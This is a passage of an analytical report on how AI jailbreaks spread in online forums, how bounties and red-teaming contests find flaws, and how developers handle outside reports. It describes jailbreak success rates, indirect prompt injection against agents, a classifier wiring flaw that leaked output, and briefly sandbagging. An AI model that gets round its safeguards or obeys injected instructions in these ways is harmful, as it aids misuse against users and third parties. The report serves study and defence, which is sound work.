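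Researchers have mostly studied these groups by reading what they post, so motives are partly guesswork. Many members seem to be curious amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that Shen and colleagues saw posting jailbreaks, 632 did so only once, and the comments under a post were often about whether the prompt worked. Other members are annoyed by refusals. One of the newer large families of jailbreaks in the study existed mainly to get explicit role-play out of chatbots, which is closer to entertainment than to crime. There is also some commerce, as people had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer it on prompt websites as a kind of service.

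Status matters too, at least for the most visible members. The best known is an anonymous researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator and often publishes jailbreaks within hours of a model's release. According to a blog profile, *The man who breaks every AI in hours*, Pliny had no background in software engineering. *TIME* magazine put Pliny on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI, the investor Marc Andreessen gave Pliny an unrestricted grant, and Pliny later received AI red-teaming contracts. Pliny's career supports the idea that people from any background can find useful flaws. But Pliny was also rewarded for speed and public display, which gives imitators a reason to post jailbreaks before reporting them, or not to report them at all.

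### A year of posted jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 on three Reddit forums, six Discord groups and three prompt websites, and added two public datasets. They identified jailbreaks by users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag, and checked the results by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks.

The paper sorts these prompts into 131 "communities", which are families of similar texts rather than groups of people. The team measured how many small edits would turn one prompt into another, linked similar pairs, and used a clustering algorithm to group them into families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small families came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The 11 larger ones averaged 24 accounts and 208 days, and appeared on seven of the 14 sources.

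Shen and colleagues' tests only weakly support their suspicion that the larger families spread because they worked better. On GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, prompts from the large families succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 64% for a sample from the small ones. Of the 129 obscure prompts in that sample, 16 succeeded more than 95% of the time, and a developer that collected only the popular jailbreaks would have missed them. The families are also not evidence of how often people independently rediscover a jailbreak, because most of the resemblance within a family probably comes from copying.

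A small core of 28 accounts kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days, sharing nine each on average. The most prolific posted 36 over 250 days in three Discord groups, and quickly moved from attacking GPT-3.5 to attacking GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Jailbreaks also grew longer, with peaks in the months when OpenAI released updated models, which is consistent with authors responding to new defences. Some of the added length may have been wasted, since the team found no statistically significant link between a prompt's length and its success.

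New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt websites 23 days later on average. One family of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit, because its users had asked one another to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. If OpenAI was watching only open forums like Reddit, it could not have seen these prompts until 142 days after they appeared on Discord. From September 2023, however, the websites supplied about three quarters of new jailbreaks.

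### What the jailbreaks unlocked, and for how long

To find out whether the jailbreaks worked, Shen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's rules prohibited. They took five prompts from each of the 11 large families and tried every prompt with every question five times, which makes 107,250 trials per model. They did this on six models, and used another language model to judge whether each response answered the question. The judge agreed with human labels about 90% of the time. These are some of the results for GPT-3.5:

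| Kind of question | Answered without a jailbreak | With the average jailbreak | With the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal activity | 5% | 52% | 100% |
| Malware | 9% | 64% | 100% |
| Fraud | 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Political lobbying | 97% | 90% | 100% |
| Average of all 13 kinds | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |

The overall average understates the jailbreaks' effect because it includes topics such as lobbying and legal advice, which the model mostly answered without a jailbreak. For fraud and malware, prompts freely available on a public forum removed most of the protection. But the judge scored only whether the response answered the question. An answer could do that and still be wrong, or contain nothing a criminal couldn't find with a search engine, so the success rates are a poor measure of how much the jailbreaks add to the risk of misuse.

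Five of the jailbreaks succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The earliest of them had been online for over 240 days, though that doesn't show it worked for that whole time. To test how long jailbreaks kept working, the team ran them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The large jailbreak families had an average success rate of 69% on the March 2023 version, 67% on the June version and 10% on the November version.

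These dates give a rough estimate of how long attackers could use the prompts. The earliest large family appeared on 8 January 2023. If its first prompts worked from the start and were typical of the rest, that time was at least 156 days, until the June version came out, and at most 302 days, until the November version did. In the software figures from the previous section, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days.

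The November version also refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they came with one of the old jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues took this as a sign that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. A safeguard that reacts to the jailbreak prompt regardless of the question may well have learned from posted examples. If so, the public posts did help the defence, though it took most of a year. The repair was incomplete, since three prompts from the small families still succeeded more than 80% of the time, and slight changes to the best large-family prompt raised its success rate from 48% to as much as 86%.

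### Newer measurements

All six of those models are long out of date, and later studies have covered less of the question. For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues gathered 198 distinct jailbreaks posted between January and May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and the rest from security forums. The researchers argue that such groups often find flaws weeks or months before formal testing does, but they support this with well-known examples rather than a count.

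In the 2025 study, researchers rewrote each jailbreak in 71 ways and tried the results on nine commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. About 2% of attempts produced harmful content, 53% were refused, and most of the others got a partial or ambiguous answer. The 2% is not comparable to the 69% from 2023, because Shen and colleagues tested prompts as people had posted them, from families that had already spread widely, while many of the 2025 rewrites may have broken a prompt that worked. Even at 2%, the average jailbreak had one or two working versions per model (71 × 0.02 ≈ 1.4), and an attacker needs only one, although a few prompts may account for most of the successes.

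Success rates ranged from 0.6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. OpenAI's newer models were harder to jailbreak than its older ones, while Anthropic's newer models were easier, so two years of public jailbreaking had not made every developer's models steadily more resistant. The rewriting methods also transferred poorly between companies, with only 17% having a success rate above 2% on more than one family of models.

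None of the 198 jailbreaks reached the high-risk threshold of 67, and the highest score was 47. Gasmi and colleagues concluded that severe threats are rare in open forums. That is plausible, since people who have a severe jailbreak may keep it private. But the score gives equal weight to potential harm, technical sophistication and popularity, so a crude, little-known prompt could score low even if its results were very dangerous. The team designed its system to retest jailbreaks after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days but had not yet done so, so the 2023 figures are still the better measure of how long jailbreaks last.

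Neither study shows what ordinary users do. Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, analyzed 2.2 million real conversations, including some from red-teaming events at the hacker conference DEF CON. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if software rated both the user's and the model's messages as toxic, and found 36,288 (1.6%). This definition is loose because it would include an exchange of insults but exclude a polite request for a poison recipe.

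Jailbreak attempts were no more complex than normal chat by most of the measures used. One of the few differences was length, and it was small. A user's message in a successful jailbreak was longer than one in a normal conversation about 60% of the time. Jailbreaks posted in 2023 were about one and a half times as long as other posted prompts, so the gap would probably be larger if most people who got toxic answers had copied a posted jailbreak. Copying may therefore be less common than the size of the forums suggests, though the loose definition of a jailbreak makes this a weak inference.

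Creo and colleagues also found that the models' replies became less toxic in June 2023, although users' messages changed little, and they attributed the improvement to model updates. Yet the June version of GPT-3.5 was hardly better than its predecessor at resisting posted jailbreaks. An update can improve a model's behavior with the general public and still leave it vulnerable to anyone who copies a jailbreak from a forum.

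The three studies support different claims:

| Study | What people posted or typed | Whether it worked | Whether anyone used it for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 1,405 posted jailbreaks, 2022–2023 | Tests on six models, and on three versions of one | No data |
| Gasmi and colleagues | 198 posted jailbreaks, 2025 | One round of tests on nine models | No data |
| Creo and colleagues | 2.2 million conversations | Inferred from toxic replies | No data |

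### Who picks up a posted jailbreak

The best-documented users are researchers. Shen and colleagues released their collection, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) combined jailbreaks from it with others from JailbreakChat to test detectors against a simulated spread of attacks. Pliny keeps a public library of jailbreaks that anyone, including an attacker, can download, and its licence lets anyone reuse them. Failure First, a group that tests AI systems, extracted 149 prompts from the library, aimed at 40 platforms, and ran them as a test set.

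Academic reuse of public jailbreaks can help attackers as well as defenders. Shen and colleagues note that researchers who build programs to generate jailbreaks automatically often start from the ones people have posted. Creo and colleagues worry that laypeople will also copy sophisticated jailbreaks from academic papers. Their data suggest that ordinary users rarely invent anything complicated. If so, publishing a jailbreak well beyond that level gives those users something they would not have found, which would put them in Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

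There is less evidence about everyone else. When two dozen accounts post variants of the same jailbreak, people are clearly copying it, but the posts don't show what they asked the model afterwards. Shen and colleagues cite research that found jailbreak prompts in underground services built on public models. So some criminals have used jailbreaks, but this doesn't show how many needed a public forum to get them.

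### The withheld jailbreak of July 2026

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models, and offered $500,000 in a challenge for reporting new risks in them. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbreaked on day 1* (2025) describes how Pliny instead announced a jailbreak on social media and listed what it had unlocked, including malware and the nerve agent VX. A private report would have protected fewer people than usual because the weights were already public, but it might still have helped with the next release.

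In July 2026, a month after other public jailbreak claims about Claude Fable 5, Pliny announced a jailbreak said to work on all major models, but this time withheld the technique for a disclosure period. Delay makes more sense for a jailbreak like this than for most, because several companies would each have to build and ship a fix, and publication would expose the users of whichever company was slowest.

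The claim was bold, given how poorly the 2025 jailbreaks carried over between companies. Later that month, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. FAR.AI jailbroke both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and costs across the four models differed by more than a hundredfold.

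This makes an easy jailbreak for all four models less likely, but it does not refute Pliny's claim. FAR.AI ran its own attacks and may not have tried Pliny's technique. Pliny and FAR.AI may also have been looking for different things. A jailbreak can work on every company's model and still unlock only mild behaviour, while FAR.AI wanted reliable help with some of the most dangerous tasks. As long as the technique stays private, outsiders cannot settle the question or check whether any fix has worked. Coordinated disclosure always has this drawback, which matters more when the finder's reputation depends on the claim.

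### Are the norms changing?

One famous member withholding one jailbreak is weak evidence of a wider change. It does suggest that members can keep their status without publishing a jailbreak, since announcing one without details still attracts attention. A norm of withholding details could take hold among the few dozen people who refine jailbreaks for months, because they have reputations to protect and may want paid work from developers. It is less likely to influence one-time posters, who made up nearly four fifths of the accounts in 2023.

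The Discord users who kept their jailbreak prompts off public sites in 2023 were hiding them from the developer so that the prompts would keep working. To outsiders, this can look the same as the waiting period in coordinated disclosure, when the developer has the details but the public does not.

Academics follow disclosure rules more often, with mixed results. Shen and colleagues reported their findings to five organisations, but only one, the model developer LMSYS, had acknowledged the findings by the time they submitted the paper. Gasmi and colleagues committed to telling developers within 48 hours about any jailbreak that scored 80 or more, then waiting 90 days before publishing. No jailbreak scored above 47, so the rule never applied.

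People who find jailbreaks also need developers to respond to them. In December 2026, the Greek technology site iGuRu.gr published a security researcher's complaint about Anthropic (*Anthropic*, 2026). In July, the researcher and staff from CERT, the group to which CERT/CC belongs, had described several ways past the safeguards of Anthropic's chatbots. Five months later, by the researcher's account, one of these methods still worked and Anthropic was not replying to emails. This is only the researcher's side, but people who hear it will have less reason to privately report any jailbreaks they find.

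## What do bug bounties and open contests find that closed testing misses?

A bug bounty gives people a place to report flaws and a reason to report them before telling anyone else. A contest does much the same for a few weeks, and its leaderboard offers the kind of status that others get by posting jailbreaks in public. Both also produce better records than a forum, because the organisers know how many people took part and can often estimate how long they worked.

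### How a jailbreak bounty works

In an ordinary security bounty, outsiders report flaws in a company's software, and the company fixes them and pays according to their severity. When OpenAI opened one in 2023, it asked researchers to report problems with its models' behaviour through a separate form. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*, the company's reason was that such problems were not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

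A jailbreak bounty has to define what counts as success, so the organiser picks a set of dangerous questions and pays for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer them. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got answers to all ten of its biology and chemistry questions, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts. Because the main prizes go only to whoever is first, someone who finds the same jailbreak later has little reason to report it. OpenAI therefore learns less than it could about how often different people find the same jailbreak.

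In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for risks that its security programme does not cover. For example, it pays for attacks in which text from a third party hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak the user's data, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles in private campaigns. The journalist Tom Quinn reported a top reward of $7,500, compared with $100,000 for security flaws.

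OpenAI raised its security rewards in November 2026. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* that a critical flaw in a product such as ChatGPT now earns up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one earns up to $172,000 including bonuses. The increase doesn't apply to jailbreaks, because it covers only vulnerabilities in OpenAI's software.

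### Invited testers and a public challenge at Anthropic

The best-documented jailbreak bounties are Anthropic's tests of its constitutional classifiers, which are safety classifiers trained on example requests and answers. A language model writes these examples from a list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an invitation-only bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, which organises such programmes. Anthropic then opened a week-long challenge to the public and added the results to a post also called *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

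| | Invited bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 applied, 405 received invitations, about 183 were active | 339 |
| Length | Two months | 3–10 February 2025 |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Task | Ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | One retry, with a list of the answers that had passed | Automatic grading |
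| Best result | No jailbreak answered all ten questions | Four participants answered all eight, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
| Payments | $95,000 | $55,000 |

In the invited bounty, a language model scored each answer against a list of details that an unprotected model had given. An answer passed if it earned at least half the unprotected model's score. Of the 113 reports, nine passed on more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report passed on more than five. They also thought that many high-scoring reports had exploited the grading rather than defeated the safeguards, for instance with long answers that earned points but were of little use.

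One report appeared to describe a universal jailbreak, but the attack depended on a mistake in how Anthropic had connected the classifier to the model. The classifier itself worked, but the mistake let up to 128 more tokens (very roughly a hundred words) reach the user after it had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would have missed this flaw, which is the clearest case in either programme of outsiders finding something because they attacked the whole system.

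The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that answered only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap. Anthropic reasoned that someone without expertise would need reliable help with nearly every step of making a weapon. That is a sensible way to measure one particular danger, but a model with no known universal jailbreak may still give dangerous answers. In the invited bounty, more than 30 reports passed on the easiest question.

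In the first five days of the public challenge, no one got through all eight questions. Anthropic announced prizes on the third day, and four participants got through all eight on the sixth and seventh days. The company judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case.

The single universal jailbreak found in the public challenge is very weak evidence that the public can find what a selected group misses. If it had been equally likely to turn up in any hour of either test, there would have been a 44% chance of it turning up in the public challenge (3,700 of 8,420 hours). The tests also differed in ways that favoured the public. The invited testers faced a prototype so cautious that it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website. By the time of the public challenge, Anthropic had developed a version that added only 0.38 percentage points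 to the refusal rate. Public participants could also have their answers graded automatically, whereas someone trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also deliberately left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have watched for people who repeatedly triggered them and updated the defence.

### Later bounties, and what their entrants missed

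Anthropic later ran similar bounties for successive classifier systems, and these come closer to the measurement needed for the many-eyes argument. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts a jailbreak as high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions, and as universal if it gets them for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Universal jailbreaks |
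|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Production version, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rate of discovery fell by almost three quarters between the oldest system and the newest, but this could be due to chance. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce fewer than four high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also raised the top prize to $35,000 for the last two systems and cut payments for jailbreaks that answered fewer questions, so people may have reported fewer of those.

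The hours of work per discovery did not rise steadily either. The four universal jailbreaks of the oldest system took their finders an average of 27 hours each, by their own estimates, and the only one found against its successor took 100. The high-risk jailbreaks of the third system took 33 hours on average, and the only one found in the production version took 30. With so few cases, one lucky or persistent tester can change the average a lot.

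Some of these jailbreaks would also be less useful to an attacker than their scores suggest, because they make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. Because the drop differed so much between the two, they expected attackers to find versions that reduced the model's abilities less.

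Entrants in the third system's bounty found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find some, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner therefore shows only that its entrants did not succeed with the tools and time they were willing to use.

Some flaws are invisible to the public however many people look. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, it gave special versions to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, including one without the model's usual biology classifiers. That version rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With all the safeguards on, every version refused, so the public would have noticed nothing wrong. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on 30 October 2026. A week later it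 received updated versions, and OpenAI supplied one that refused every request in the test. The model was released publicly on 17 November. Closed testers had the access needed to find this flaw, and they found it early enough for OpenAI to fix it before any user could exploit it.

### Contests with thousands of entrants

Contests had drawn large crowds before these bounties existed. Schulhoff and colleagues wrote up HackAPrompt, a worldwide prompt-hacking competition, in 2023, and *GPT-Red* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming, cites their work. DEF CON also held a public exercise in 2023. The organisers of its successor wanted participants to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to a prize-winner's account published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

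Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. It tested AI agents, which are models that can use tools to act for a user. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. For example, participants tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records and to get a shopping agent to buy a gun for a 14-year-old. Automated judges scored the attempts, and government experts settled appeals. The agents ran on 22 models, some not yet released, and prizes totaled $171,800.

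More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and contestants produced every type of violation on every model. Attacks made by talking to the agent directly worked in 5.7% of sessions. Indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, worked in 27.1%. An ordinary chatbot test would have missed indirect injection, which matters more for agents because the victim is an innocent user.

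Attacks that beat the more resistant models usually worked on weaker ones too. Gasmi and colleagues found that their rewritten forum jailbreaks transferred poorly between companies, but the two results are not directly comparable. They tried every rewrite, while the contest paper followed only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere, and most of its successes involved different targets from theirs. The contest result gives developers a reason to share reports, since a flaw in one company's agent is likely to exist in other companies' agents.

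*What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-OSS challenge of August 2025 asked instead for "novel" vulnerabilities. Teams of up to five had 21 days to prepare a single entry on the smaller GPT-OSS model, and ten winners were to share the $500,000 equally, according to the news site Turkmenportal. MCML's *Top 20 in OpenAI’s Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports more than 5,900 participants and more than 600 entries.

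Limiting each team to one entry discouraged people from submitting hundreds of small variations. Two entries covered problems that a bounty with ten fixed questions would not have paid for. The blogger ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, received an honourable mention for work on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs worse when it recognises a test. Holistic AI, one of the ten winners, highlighted flaws in whole agent systems built around a model.

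By October 2026, Gray Swan's contests had become more technical. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the new one offered $300,000 for indirect prompt injections, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. Each agent being tested must have a human participant in charge of it. In the company's 2024 contest, some models had failed within minutes, and clever contestants could usually break even the better-defended ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models were now much more robust, that attacks took more expertise to set up, and that fewer people were both able and willing to do it.

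### Do more testers find more flaws?

The 2025 agent contest suggests that a few experts can cover almost all of a fixed set of tasks on their own. The contest had 44 scenarios and 22 models, which made 968 combinations to break. Gray Swan's published leaderboard, ranked by "unique breaks", has five people tied at 924. If a unique break means one scenario on one model, each of the five broke about 95% of the combinations. The top ten, about 0.5% of the entrants, accounted for at least 14% of all successes and won 31% of the prize money.

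The other entrants did add variety, but many of the 62,000 successful attacks reused a template with a new harmful request filled in. One template worked on 58% of the tasks for one Google model and a third of the tasks for two models from other companies. For a benchmark, the organisers kept only attacks that passed a stricter judge, and at most five for each combination of task and model, which left 4,700. That total requires usable attacks for at least 940 of the 968 combinations, so a smaller crowd could probably have produced nearly the same benchmark.

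A large group of testers is more likely than a small one to include someone with the right skill. In Anthropic's public challenge, 4 of the 339 participants answered all eight questions. A random ten participants would have had about an 11% chance of including at least one of the four, and a random hundred about 75%. Organisers who could identify the four in advance would need only them, but they often can't, because the skill does not follow from any obvious qualification. Fredrikson said that the best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne.

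Once a contest has identified such people, organisers can invite them back. Gray Swan offers its top performers paid testing work and runs private contests in which vetted testers sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without safeguards. The same names also recur across open contests. Valen Tagliabue was the first to get through all eight of Anthropic's questions, and the 2023 HackAPrompt paper lists a V. Tagliabue, probably the same person, as an author. Open entry may therefore be most valuable at the start, or after a change in technology that rewards new skills, and less valuable when the same community is given the same tests again.

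Large crowds also create work. GitHub, the code-sharing site, split its bug bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Anthropic had a smaller problem with people who seemed to want free use of its model. It stopped giving bounty participants general credits, and when counting attempts, it excluded users whose requests its classifiers rarely blocked.

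### What a finding costs

Dividing the prize money by the number of findings gives a rough price for each.

| Programme | Prize money | Result | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's invited bounty | $95,000 | 9 reports that passed on more than six of ten questions | $10,600 |
| Anthropic's public challenge | $55,000 | 4 participants who answered all eight questions | $13,750 |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | 62,000 successful attacks | $2.77 |
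| OpenAI's GPT-OSS contest | $500,000 | 10 winning entries | $50,000 |

The Gray Swan figure is low mainly because it includes repeats. Dividing the same money among the benchmark's 4,700 selected attacks gives about $37 each. The public challenge produced only one clearly universal jailbreak, so if only those count, its cost per finding was $55,000. None of these sums includes staff, computing or the time spent judging entries.

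Open contests also rely heavily on unpaid work. Anthropic paid about $20 per estimated hour in its invitation-only bounty and $15 in its public challenge, where the four participants who finished received all the money and the other 335 received nothing. This makes contests cheap for developers, but it also makes them dependent on people staying interested. Fredrikson said that Gray Swan's community of about 15,000 would be shrinking if the company didn't work to keep it engaged.

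### What organisers publish and repair

Results are hardest to find for biology, where flaws could do the most damage. OpenAI's first biology bounty, on ChatGPT agent, had the same prizes and number of questions as the later one for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the number of questions to five and limited testing to a single product. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned these rounds into a continuing private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, but its announcement included no results from the earlier rounds. Participants can't publish their own results because the confidentiality agreement they sign covers prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5 Bio Bug Bounty to Test Universal Jailbreak Risks*.

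Bounty organizers have good reason to keep a working biological jailbreak secret, but disclosing the number of participants, the hours they worked and whether anyone won would help an attacker far less. Without this information, the public cannot tell whether nobody could win a bounty or somebody won it within hours.

Anthropic has published that kind of information and general descriptions of the attacks that worked, while omitting some details of its defences. Further tests of the older classifiers revealed two types of attack that succeeded because separate classifiers judged requests and answers, so the company replaced them with one classifier that reads both together. Cunningham and colleagues do not date the individual discoveries, so nobody can calculate an exposure window from this. The new production system was running on real traffic by December 2025, ten months after the public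 challenge, but only in a trial that measured what it would have blocked.

The organisers of the 2025 agent contest planned to release test cases but keep their leaderboard private and update it through new competitions, so that developers could not simply train against known attacks. They tried attacks selected from the contest on 19 models, including two that had not been in it, and most agents broke nearly all the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Fredrikson says models have since become more robust, which is plausible, but he sells this kind of testing and did not link the improvement to particular contest entries.

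Entrants in the GPT-OSS contest published write-ups on Kaggle, the website that hosted it. ndurner's *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded* describes the closing symposium, where the winners presented their work. Other researchers could build on the findings immediately, but so could anyone who wanted to misuse the model, because OpenAI could not fix downloaded copies.

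## Do developers accept and share flaw reports from outsiders?

Bounties and contests pay only for the kind of flaw the organizer chooses, usually for a limited time. Anyone who finds another kind of flaw, or finds one outside that period, has to work out which company to tell and whether it accepts such reports. Many companies that sell AI products have no way to receive flaw reports.

### Finding somewhere to send a report

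Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI companies handle flaw reports. They took the companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists, which cover developers of models, applications and AI development tools. They searched for reporting policies on bug bounty platforms, company websites and the standard file where websites list a security contact. They found no policy or contact address for 96 companies (36%). About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying for them, and 8% gave only a contact address.

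The 36% figure overstates the problem for the best-known chatbots, because only 8% of model developers had no reporting channel, compared with 68% of companies that sell data science and machine learning platforms. But a channel built for software flaws may not accept reports of flaws in a model. Only 48 of the 264 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and only about half of model developers did.

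Piao and colleagues counted how often these policies put each kind of AI flaw in or out of scope. Some of the results were:

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data the user should not see | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
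| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements presented as fact) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

(The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination.) The percentages are based on very few policies. Only 11 companies took a position on jailbreaks, and if one more company had accepted them, the share would have risen from 27% to a third. Still, only three of 264 companies said publicly that they would treat a jailbreak as an eligible flaw.

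Companies mostly accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their customers, such as flaws that let someone steal data or copy a model. The victim of a jailbreak is more often a stranger, such as someone defrauded with the model's help. Google's stated reasons for excluding jailbreaks fit this pattern. One was that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session". That is true of the session itself, but the user can still use the answer to harm other people. Google also thought that it might not be possible to prevent jailbreaks completely.

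Other companies gave similar reasons for excluding AI flaws in general. Eight said reporters had shown too little impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that such flaws were hard to reproduce, and four that the risk was low. Two, including OpenAI, said they could not patch such flaws directly. That is a fair reason not to pay for them as ordinary bugs, but the reports are still worth accepting, because a developer that knows of a jailbreak can at least watch for people using it.

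Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

- Proactive companies (46, or 17%) say how they handle AI flaws. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, encourage such reports, and many of the nine publish testing guides or examples. Another 29 simply add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, including OpenAI, send reporters to a separate, unpaid channel.
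- Silent companies (115, or 44%) take reports but have not updated their policies for AI. Some accept AI flaws anyway. The coding tool Cursor patched a prompt injection flaw that its policy did not mention.
- Restrictive companies (103, or 39%) are mostly the 96 with no channel. Only seven explicitly refuse reports about AI.

A company can therefore count as proactive and still not accept jailbreak reports, as is the case with Google. The study also covers written policies, which may differ from how staff handle reports. It ended in August 2025, when many companies were still revising their rules.

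The largest developers changed little over the following year. The Future of Life Institute's comparison *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (July 2025) listed Google's abuse programme as excluding jailbreaks and Meta's bounties as limited to privacy and security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) found that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then called SpaceXAI) still excluded jailbreaks, and that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report one.

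### What reporters and developers want from each other

An outsider who finds a reporting channel then has to fill in its form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by developers, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. Three allowed anonymous reports, nine had a way to make the flaw public, and eight had some process for sharing reports with other organisations. OpenAI's security form had seven fields, four of them compulsory. The form from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, had 53 fields, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA required at least 18.

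Between June and August 2025, Longpre and colleagues also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Some were red-teamers, who used a prototype form to report flaws they had found. Reporters wanted short forms and warned that long ones would put people off. Developers wanted more detail, because the same model can behave differently depending on its version, its settings and the product it runs in, but most forms asked only for the model's name.

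Developers also wanted to know whether the reporter had published the flaw or was about to. They need this to judge whether attackers may already know of the flaw and therefore how urgently to fix it. Only two of the 12 forms asked about publication.

Developers have their own complaints about reports, starting with how many they receive. The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties* reports that Microsoft paid a record $20 million to 562 researchers in its latest bounty year, up from about $17 million to 344 the year before, and that Apple limited how many bugs each researcher could submit. Those programmes cover ordinary software. Jailbreak reports may be harder to sort, because two prompts can look different but exploit the same weakness. The red-teamers Longpre and colleagues consulted expected near-copies to overwhelm a shared reporting system unless software compared the meaning of reports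 as well as their wording.

Many reported jailbreaks are also harmless. OpenAI excludes those that only make a model use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude harm that people could already do with other tools, and offer no reward for issues Google already knows about. Without these rules, which apply the idea of marginal risk, staff could spend most of their time on trivial reports.

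The developer alone decides whether a reported flaw is harmless or already known, and it can be wrong. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that attackers could hijack AI agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and steal the agents' access keys. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*, GitHub first dismissed Guan's report as a known issue that it could not reproduce, and later paid $500 for it. A less persistent researcher might have given up after the dismissal.

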